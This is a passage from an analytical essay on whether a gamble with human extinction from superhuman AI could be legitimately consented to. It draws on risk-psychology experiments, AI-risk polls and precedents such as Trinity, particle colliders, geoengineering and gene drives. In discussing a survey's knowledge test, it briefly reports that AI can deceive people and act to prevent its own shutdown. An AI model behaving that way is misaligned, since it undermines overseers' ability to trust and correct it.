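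Medical decisions are the most similar to the 90/10 project, because participants have to think about illness and death. When people choose for others, they are more likely to pick a treatment that prevents a deadly illness than when choosing for themselves, but also more likely to refuse a treatment that might itself kill. The project resembles both kinds of treatment, so these results don't show whether people choosing for others would favor it.

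People also seem to feel less strongly about a stranger's prospects than about their own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, found that people were more cautious about gains for themselves than for a stranger, and more willing to gamble to avoid their own losses than a stranger's. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* describes a similar pattern in choices that affected real recipients. Cautious participants took more risks for strangers than for themselves, while bold ones took fewer. Neither group chose differently for friends than for themselves.

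Findings are mixed. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more cautious about gains for others than for themselves when they learned about the gamble from experience. The difference disappeared when they also had a description of the gamble. Nobody can learn the odds of extinction from experience, so anyone deciding on the 90/10 project would have to rely on a description.

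All of these experiments differ greatly from a gamble with 8 billion lives. Most of the financial experiments that paid real money involved single-digit sums, and the medical choices were hypothetical. Only 5 of the 78 results that Batteux and colleagues collected concerned decisions for a group, which could be as small as two people. The relationship studies all used or adapted the same set of scenarios, so the largest difference may partly reflect those scenarios.

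The builders of the 90/10 project would also be risking their own lives, which gives them a reason to be careful that the participants in these experiments lacked. But Batteux and colleagues mention an investment experiment in which people took more risk for others than for themselves until the researchers held them accountable for their choices. If the 90/10 project failed, nobody would be left to hold the builders accountable.

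### Losing a vote

Political scientists have tested whether people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they had a vote on it. These experiments measure legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense, meaning whether people believe a decision has authority.

In 2012 Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson published a randomised field experiment that compared several ways of making a decision. They found that whether people saw the decision as legitimate depended mainly on whether they had been personally involved, for example by voting directly. This suggests that the builders of the 90/10 project would meet less resentment if they held a ballot.

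Later work by some of the same researchers is less encouraging. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that democratic governments can do little to make people accept a policy by changing how they decide on it. Whether people get the result they wanted matters most by far. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* presents two survey experiments with the general public, in which people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who had wanted something else.

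The earlier and later findings are compatible, because a vote may make losers somewhat more willing to accept a decision and still leave them far less willing than the winners. The 3.2 billion people who voted against the 90/10 project would probably be less willing to accept the result than the losers in these experiments, who weren't facing a one in ten chance of death.

These results also give a reason to distrust approval in hindsight. If the project succeeded, many people who had voted no would be healthy and rich, and might say they accepted the decision after all. But they would probably be approving of the outcome, and their approval wouldn't show that the vote had given anyone the right to endanger them.

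### Chosen and imposed dangers

In 1969 the risk analyst Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent matters to people by comparing the death rates of various activities with the benefits people got from them. He estimated that, for similar benefits, the public accepts risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. If that ratio held for extreme dangers, someone who would accept at most a 1 in 10 chance of death by choice would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance imposed by others.

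Starr inferred what people accept from the risks they already live with. This is a serious weakness, since a man may keep a dangerous job because he doesn't know about the danger or can't find other work. When the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in the 1970s, many of them thought that existing risks were too high. Voluntary and involuntary activities also differ in other ways. A fatal skiing accident usually kills one person, whereas a failure at a nuclear plant may harm thousands and frightens people more. Some of the gap that Starr attributed to choice may come from this fear of catastrophes. The 90/10 project would be both involuntary for the dissenters and catastrophic if it failed, so on either explanation people would probably tolerate much less risk from it than from skiing.

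In 1993 the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. About 51% said they would accept it. When the interviewers repeated the question and added that every resident would get compensation, support fell to about 25%. The economists concluded that the offer of money had undermined the residents' sense of civic duty, since people who would have accepted the waste for their country's sake didn't want to be paid to do so.

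This counts against the idea that the builders could win consent by paying for it, because an offer of money can lose supporters as well as gain them. It also shows how fragile a narrow majority can be, since the offer didn't make the waste any more dangerous. However, Switzerland had to store its waste somewhere, whereas nobody has to carry out the 90/10 project, so there may be less civic duty for money to undermine in that case.

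### Polls on the danger from AI

The most relevant recent polls concern artificial intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. About 64% thought nobody should develop such systems until they are safe and controllable, including 30% who thought nobody ever should. Only 5% wanted companies to develop them as quickly as possible.

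The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on this issue, wrote and circulated an open letter calling for a halt to superintelligence, and the poll was conducted alongside it (Fortune, 2025). A sponsor can influence results through what it tells respondents, though that doesn't make these results false. This survey's description included the claim that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. A survey paid for by an AI company might have mentioned researchers with different views.

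Polls from the autumn of 2026 asked Americans more directly about the danger to humanity, and got very different numbers:

- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 63% said either that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or that the risk was significant or moderate.
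- In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction.

Americans can hardly have changed their minds that much in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the wording. A homeowner can be concerned about fire while thinking one is very unlikely. "Moderate" may mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. None of these answers is a probability, so nobody can use them to tell whether respondents think a gamble is worth taking.

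Politico's pollsters, Public First, also interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, 45% to 51% wanted to pause development of more powerful AI and 31% to 40% wanted it to continue, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). More than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

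These six countries have about 650 million people, or 8% of humanity, and none is in Asia, Africa or Latin America, where opinion may differ. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. The two polls don't contradict each other, because someone can like the AI on her phone and still oppose risking extinction. But Gallup's result is a reason not to assume that everyone who would be at risk shares Western opinion.

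### How the alternatives change the answer

Support for a pause depends heavily on what else respondents can choose. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), respondents read that some experts wanted developers to pause work on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks" until governments regulated it more strictly. They could support or oppose the idea. Other pollsters have offered a choice between a pause and an alternative.

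| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | For or against an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% for |
| Politico, 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
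| Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | Stop until experts can evaluate safety, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Polls support both the claim that two thirds of Americans want a pause and the claim that fewer than a third want to stop. The first two polls let people approve of caution without giving anything up. Politico's respondents had to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing, and Quinnipiac's could choose a milder form of caution, which many did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The passage of time is unlikely to explain the difference between the polls, since the September 2026 polls followed a wave of public warnings about AI, which should have made a pause more popular.

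Some questions combine several proposals. Common Dreams reports a Data for Progress poll in which more than two thirds of voters backed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. A voter who wanted the rules but not the ban had to accept or reject both.

Rivalry between countries is another common alternative. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. But in the Politico poll, nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

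Pollsters can reduce this problem by comparing the same proposal with several others. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which American voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This is better evidence of a settled preference than if voters had preferred the standards to a single weak alternative, although the institute still chose the alternatives.

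The web page where visitors vote on the 90/10 gamble has most of these faults. It calls the good outcome "Utopia", lists it first, and offers no safer or later version of the project. It also quotes prominent people who think AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, which might push visitors the other way. Above all, the voters are self-selected, so the result wouldn't show what humanity thinks. Most of the votes might be no if people who fear AI shared the link, or yes if investors shared it.

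Describing the gamble differently might also change the vote. People tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses. A ballot that described ordinary life as something good to keep would probably get fewer yes votes than one that reminded voters they would all die anyway. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is of the second kind. Both descriptions could be accurate, so the builders couldn't remove this influence just by making every sentence on the ballot true.

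### What respondents know

The Future of Life Institute's survey included a 16-question test on what AI can already do. Among the people who scored highest, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is safe or never be built, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. The institute concludes that people who know more about AI are more cautious about it.

The test makes this conclusion less certain. It included questions about whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer to both was yes. People who already believed alarming things about AI therefore scored higher, and it is not surprising that they were also more cautious.

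Self-reported knowledge gives almost the opposite result. Among respondents who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI. These people may understand the technology better than a short test can show, but they may also be overconfident, or their jobs may depend on AI. The survey can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how a better-informed public would vote.

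Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. When asked about the potential extinction of humanity, 66% called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others may have chosen "very bad" because they thought extinction itself would be very bad.

Even a clear survey answer may not reflect much thought. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered US voters. Half said that AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. People who seldom think about a subject can still have sensible views on it, but those views are more likely to change once a campaign begins.

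The answers also depend on whose interests people consider. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. At least 8% must therefore think that it benefits them but not society.

### Who people want to decide

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most often wanted international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with national regulators close behind. Technology companies came fourth, though people who scored lowest on the knowledge test put them first.

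Gold reports that both Democratic and Republican voters wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide. The survey was commissioned for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Few people will side with billionaires against the public, and the result might have been different if the choice had been between the public and scientists.

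Balara found little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI. Poll results are more consistent on whom Americans distrust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

Public opinion on who should decide could matter morally. If most people want scientists to decide, scientists have a better claim to do so than a company does. But people who choose scientists in a poll haven't agreed to accept whatever the scientists decide, and those who choose an international body may be imagining one that would forbid the risk.

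### Whether a poll can endorse a gamble

A good random sample of 2,000 people can predict a national vote to within a few percentage points, but predicting that people would agree to a risk doesn't mean they have agreed to it. People the pollsters didn't call haven't agreed to anything, and those who answered were only giving an opinion, which they could expect to have no direct effect.

A poll doesn't confer authority, because nobody agreed beforehand to be bound by the result. The Future of Life Institute calls the public's preferences "a clear mandate" for caution in its survey summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). This is an exaggeration, although legislators have good reason to take those preferences seriously. A poll, like any vote, is also weaker evidence about whether a gamble is wise when people rely on the same news,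 because Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that they judge independently.

Polls are most useful for finding out what people want, and they can show that a claim of public support is false. A company that said the public wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible would have to explain why only 5% of American adults chose that option.

The institute also organized the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which would keep a ban in place until there was "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A poll could help show whether that condition had been met, but only if the question described the actual project and its risks. Asking whether people are concerned about AI, or how fast companies should develop it, doesn't reveal what chance of extinction they would accept. Häggström thinks the average person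 would refuse even 1%, but this is still a guess. A better survey would offer separate random samples the same benefits at risks of 10%, 1% and one in a million, and let respondents choose a delay.

About a third of the respondents to the institute's survey would allow superhuman AI once it was safe and controllable. A project with a known 10% chance of killing everyone doesn't meet that condition, so its builders couldn't count those respondents as supporters.

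## Past decisions that put many at risk

Scientists and officials have several times had to decide whether to proceed with a project that might end in catastrophe, but nobody has ever put a risk to human survival to a vote. The builders of the first atomic bomb and of the large particle colliders let experts decide. More recent projects to cool the planet and to modify mosquitoes had to deal with the people they would affect.

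### Trinity

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei began to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory developing reactors to make plutonium. They met at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite.

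The Manhattan Project scientists went ahead before experiments had settled whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they worried that Germany would build a bomb first and saw no option but to continue while trying to work out the risk. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low, but nobody could call it impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945.

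Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the theoretical argument in a classified report the following year, after the United States had already tested one bomb and dropped two more on Japan. They had no measurements of how often the nuclei would react, so they estimated this from the size of the nuclei. They compared the energy that fusion would add with the energy that the hot air would lose as X-rays, and found that the loss was always greater. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing, but notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. Teller and his colleagues called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory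 experimental basis.

Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did that work in the early 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose, although for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data were for. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller's group had assumed. The people who approved the test had been right, but they made their decision years before the best evidence for it was available.

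The risk figure attached to Trinity comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck. In Kent's account, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is one-ninth as large. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first figure means about 7,000 expected deaths and the second fewer than 800.

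Neither figure seems to have come from a real calculation. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the three-in-a-million figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, and infers that Compton did regard such a risk as roughly the most he could accept. That is plausible, but Compton was speaking fourteen years after the test, and the threshold he remembered may not have guided anyone at the time.

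Secrecy ruled out asking the public. The scientists' best defence is that they were trying to prevent a greater danger, a German bomb. But Compton reportedly told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, so even he didn't think that a German victory would justify a serious chance of extinction. Germany had also surrendered two months before the test. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb when he met Stalin, but neither was the reason that had persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer in 1942. If a risk has to be justifiable at every stage, as Frick holds, the scientists needed a new argument in 1945.

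We can learn little about the odds from the fact that the air didn't ignite, because even if the risk had been 10%, people would still have had a 90% chance of surviving. The Oak Ridge measurements are far better evidence. The test did cause a smaller harm, since its fallout landed on ranches and villages in New Mexico whose residents had not been warned.

### The colliders

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, the year before it started running, newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. The main fear was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a type of quark not found in ordinary nuclei. If a negatively charged strangelet lasted long enough, it might attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. According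 to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist who seems to have set off the alarm was trying to calm fears about black holes.

That physicist, Frank Wilczek, then helped write the official safety review with colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yale. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that they considered a catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory and saw no reason for delay. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, separately reached the same conclusion. But CERN was planning similar collisions, so it had a stake in the answer.

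Both groups also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter, and stars don't explode often enough for strangelets to be destroying many of them. If collisions like those at RHIC were very dangerous, astronomers should have noticed. The physicists used this evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk, but those limits depended heavily on their assumptions about how strangelets would behave.

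| Upper limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Review panel, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Review panel, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Review panel, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The expected deaths are calculated by Kent's method, which multiplies each limit by the 6 billion people then alive. The limits come from the panel's revised paper. In the first version, the two weaker limits were ten times higher, and one allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, but the panel still described them as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

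The CERN group made a similar mistake when it claimed that its result made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. A risk of 2 in 100 million per decade gives about a 63% chance of catastrophe over those 50 million decades. After Kent's criticisms, the panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven neither sought new authorisation nor drew the public's attention to the change. *The Black Hole Case* adds that journalists lost interest once the original reports came out and did not return to the story when the errors became known.

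Kent treats the figures as upper limits on the risk rather than estimates of it, and he accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He asks only whether the limits are low enough to reassure people without help from theory, which he tests by asking whether they would be happy to proceed if the real risk were as high as the limit. He is sure that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The CERN group's limit was therefore not low enough, on the usual assumption that a small chance of a huge disaster is at least as bad as the certain deaths of as many people as it would kill on average.

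Kent then considers what risk would be acceptable. To keep expected deaths well below one, the risk must be far below 1 in 6 billion. British rules on nuclear waste are stricter. They require operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people until it is below one in a million a year. He scales this up to the world's population and gets a limit of about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. If future generations count as well, he suggests 10<sup>−22</sup>.

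The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Some people involved in policy at the laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everybody dies eventually.

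Kent's figure of 10<sup>−22</sup> seems impractical as a rule, because hardly anyone could show that an experiment met it. He concedes that the benefits of research might justify a looser standard. His complaint about who set the standard is more persuasive. Physicists and administrators, most of whom wanted the experiment to go ahead, used their own judgment to choose the acceptable level of risk as they went along. He wants society to agree on a limit beforehand, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate over whether it meets that limit.

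### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a further reason to doubt very small risk figures. An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion is really giving its chance if her argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of her argument. The chance that people should care about is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

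Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the expert's figure. The possibility of a flaw matters when somebody claims that a risk is tiny, but it adds hardly anything to a risk that is already large, such as the 10% in the 90/10 project.

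Serious flaws in scientific work are not rare. Under one statistical model, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may do better, but they too make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat.

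The CERN group's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival whether such disasters were common or rare. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

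This episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts overlook flaws in important safety arguments. But it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and their calculation depends on how often that happens. They apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's larger machine, which critics feared would create black holes. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15%, or below about 1 in 700,000 under Kent's stricter limit of one expected death.

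Nobody knows how to estimate that last number. A physicist might say it is minuscule, since almost every story about how an experiment could destroy the world is false. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody should assume this without an argument. They also deny that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil. No one can describe how dropping a pencil would end the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, whereas physicists themselves had described possible ways for colliders to cause a disaster. That distinction is fair, but the number is still unknown, so their paper gives a better reason for more checking than for cancelling the LHC.

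Ord and colleagues regard a later study of the LHC as a good model. It argues first that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, it argues, stable black holes would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If that is wrong too, the dense stars we still see would have captured such black holes and been destroyed long ago, unless the black holes grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before its natural end. The safety case fails only if all three arguments fail. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a second team of experts look for flaws in every safety report.

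People outside physics could challenge the LHC only in court. Walter Wagner, who had already sued over RHIC, and a co-plaintiff filed a case in Hawaii in 2008 to stop it. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court later held that Wagner had no standing, partly because his fear was speculative and partly because the American government did not control CERN. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in 2008, and Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint in 2010. None of these courts held a full trial on whether the machine was safe.

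This leaves a gap in accountability, because a court that demands proof of a likely injury will turn away anyone who fears an unlikely extinction, and nobody could bring a case after an extinction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) draws on Ord and colleagues to argue that most of the possible risk from the LHC lies in the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. Judges may not understand particle physics, but they can ask who wrote an assessment, what its authors stood to gain and whether anyone independent has checked it.

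Both colliders have run for years without a disaster but, as with Trinity, this is much weaker evidence of their safety than the physics is. CERN's member states had approved and paid for the LHC, so its managers had a political mandate of sorts, but those states contained less than a tenth of the people a disaster would have killed.

### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It would affect every country and might change rainfall in some that had never agreed to it. In 2009, a group of British academics drew up the Oxford Principles, under which researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of those their work affects. In "Consenting to Geoengineering" (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong pointed out that most writers on the subject had only explicit consent in mind. He compared it with implicit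 and hypothetical consent and argued for looking beyond explicit consent.

Nobody can get explicit consent from everyone on Earth, so Wong was right to ask what could take its place. Implicit consent doesn't look promising. A person who stays in a town and uses its roads may have accepted the town's rules, but nobody can move out of the atmosphere. Hypothetical consent avoids that problem, but it lets somebody else decide what people would say.

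Researchers at Harvard planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), in which a balloon would eventually release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust or a similar material and measure how it behaved. They first wanted to test the balloon, without releasing anything, near Kiruna in the far north of Sweden in June 2021. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to object that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. They also argued that solar geoengineering was too dangerous to pursue and that the prospect of it might weaken efforts to cut emissions.

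The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight in March. Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the university ended the project in 2024.

The flight posed no more danger than an ordinary weather balloon, so no risk figure played any part in the decision. The Saami, who number perhaps 80,000, or one in 100,000 people alive, objected to where the research might lead. They had no legal veto, but they succeeded because the people in charge cared about public opinion and could stop without losing much.

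In 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking anyone's permission. Early the next year the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. Make Sunsets continued in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to pay for its flights. Stardust, a much larger venture founded by Israeli scientists, raised 60 million dollars from investors in 2025. It says it would deploy its particles only if governments asked it to.

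The researchers who set up an advisory committee and published their plans never released any particles. A company that consulted nobody did release some, though far too little to affect the climate. This matches the pattern in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's example of twenty countries, where the actor least inclined to hold back decides for everyone. A norm of seeking consent restrains only those who follow it, unless a government enforces it.

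### The mosquitoes of Bana

Malaria kills about 14,000 people a year in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria, a nonprofit research consortium, wants to use a gene drive to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry the disease. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Because such a change can spread through a whole species, and mosquitoes cross borders, the consortium has worked in stages, starting with modified mosquitoes that have no gene drive.

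Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*, describe how the researchers sought permission for the first release, in the village of Bana. They followed a scheme that divides people into the "community", who live near enough to a release site to have an immediate interest in it, "stakeholders", who have a personal or professional interest, and the "public", who are everyone else. Only the community could decide whether to allow the release. The researchers informed the other two groups and consulted some of their members, including groups opposed to biotechnology.

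The researchers spent years on the village's decision:

1. They held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how the village was governed and which groups might be left out.
2. They agreed on words for ideas that had no name in the local language, and explained the project with pictures and a play.
3. They drew up a list of people who could speak for the village, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and presented it to an open meeting for confirmation.
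4. After an ethics committee had approved the procedure, four of these representatives signed on behalf of the village. They were the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council.

In 2014, 78% of the villagers surveyed wrongly believed that male mosquitoes transmit malaria, and by 2019 only 10% did. This mattered because the researchers planned to release males. An audit in 2017 praised the researchers' knowledge of the village but found gaps in their analysis of how power relations might affect its decisions. Two of the three auditors worked for Target Malaria.

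On 1 July 2019 the researchers released about 6,400 sterile modified males and some 8,500 unmodified ones. They wanted only to learn how long the insects lived and how far they flew, and did not expect any effect on malaria. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* reports that both the national biosafety agency and an ethics committee had approved the release.

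The same paper gives Bana's population as about 759, so each signature represented some 190 people. A villager who disagreed could argue but could not refuse for herself. Roberts and Thizy (2022), in *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy*, openly accept this and use the term "community agreement" instead of individual consent when an intervention covers a whole area. They argue that the nearest communities should have priority because they bear most of the risk. For a long time, Target Malaria had one person working with international organisations and the wider public, and about twenty working with communities in three African countries.

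Moloo (2018), writing before the release, thought it far from clear that the villagers had given anything close to free, prior and informed consent. She described the sterile mosquitoes as a first step towards releasing a gene drive. The account by Pare Toe and colleagues answers part of this criticism by documenting a serious effort to inform people and let them decide, but the researchers wrote that account themselves. Even perfect consent in Bana would have covered only the sterile males, which could not pass on their modification. The village had no authority to accept a gene drive on behalf of people in Mali or Ghana.

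Target Malaria (2025) reports that two government agencies and an ethics committee approved the project's next stage, a release of mosquitoes that could breed but carried no gene drive, and that the villages concerned agreed to it. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that on 11 August 2025 researchers released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan. They had altered these males to father almost only sons. A week later the government told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August it ended the project. Officials sealed the laboratories and ordered all the samples destroyed. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) adds that the released males were killed with insecticide.

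Accounts conflict on why Burkina Faso ended the malaria project. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, notes that the ministry gave no reason in its announcement, but according to a summary of Kupferschmidt's article, the government cited a lack of public support after a campaign of disinformation. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) puts the decision in the context of the military government's pressure on many non-governmental organisations.

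A national government has a better claim than a village to decide about something that could spread across the country. But this government took power in a coup, and nobody knows what most Burkinabè thought, so the halt is poor evidence that the people refused. The government did not hand the decision back to the villages either. The people with the most at stake, those who will catch malaria in the coming decades, had no clear way to influence the result. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* criticizes campaigners for describing the risks of gene drives vividly and saying much less about the risks of doing nothing.

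### Comparing the four

| Case | Who decided | Whom they asked | Risk figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Scientists and officials, in secret | Nobody outside the project | "Three in a million", reported in 1959 | The test went ahead without igniting the air |
| Colliders | Laboratories and the governments funding them | Physicists | For RHIC, upper limits from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion | Both ran without disaster, and the lawsuits failed |
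| SCoPEx | The Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard | Nobody in the region until people objected | None, since the flight would release nothing | The corporation cancelled the flight |
| Gene drives | Regulators, ethics committees and village representatives | People living near the release sites | No single figure, but an environmental assessment in 2025 | Two releases, after which the government ended the project |

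Nobody consulted the public about Trinity or the colliders. But Brookhaven's panel published its reasoning about RHIC, which allowed Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom to find mistakes in the safety case. At Los Alamos, only people inside the project could look for mistakes. Openness improved the evidence about RHIC, but it didn't give anyone a vote on the experiment or make it permissible.

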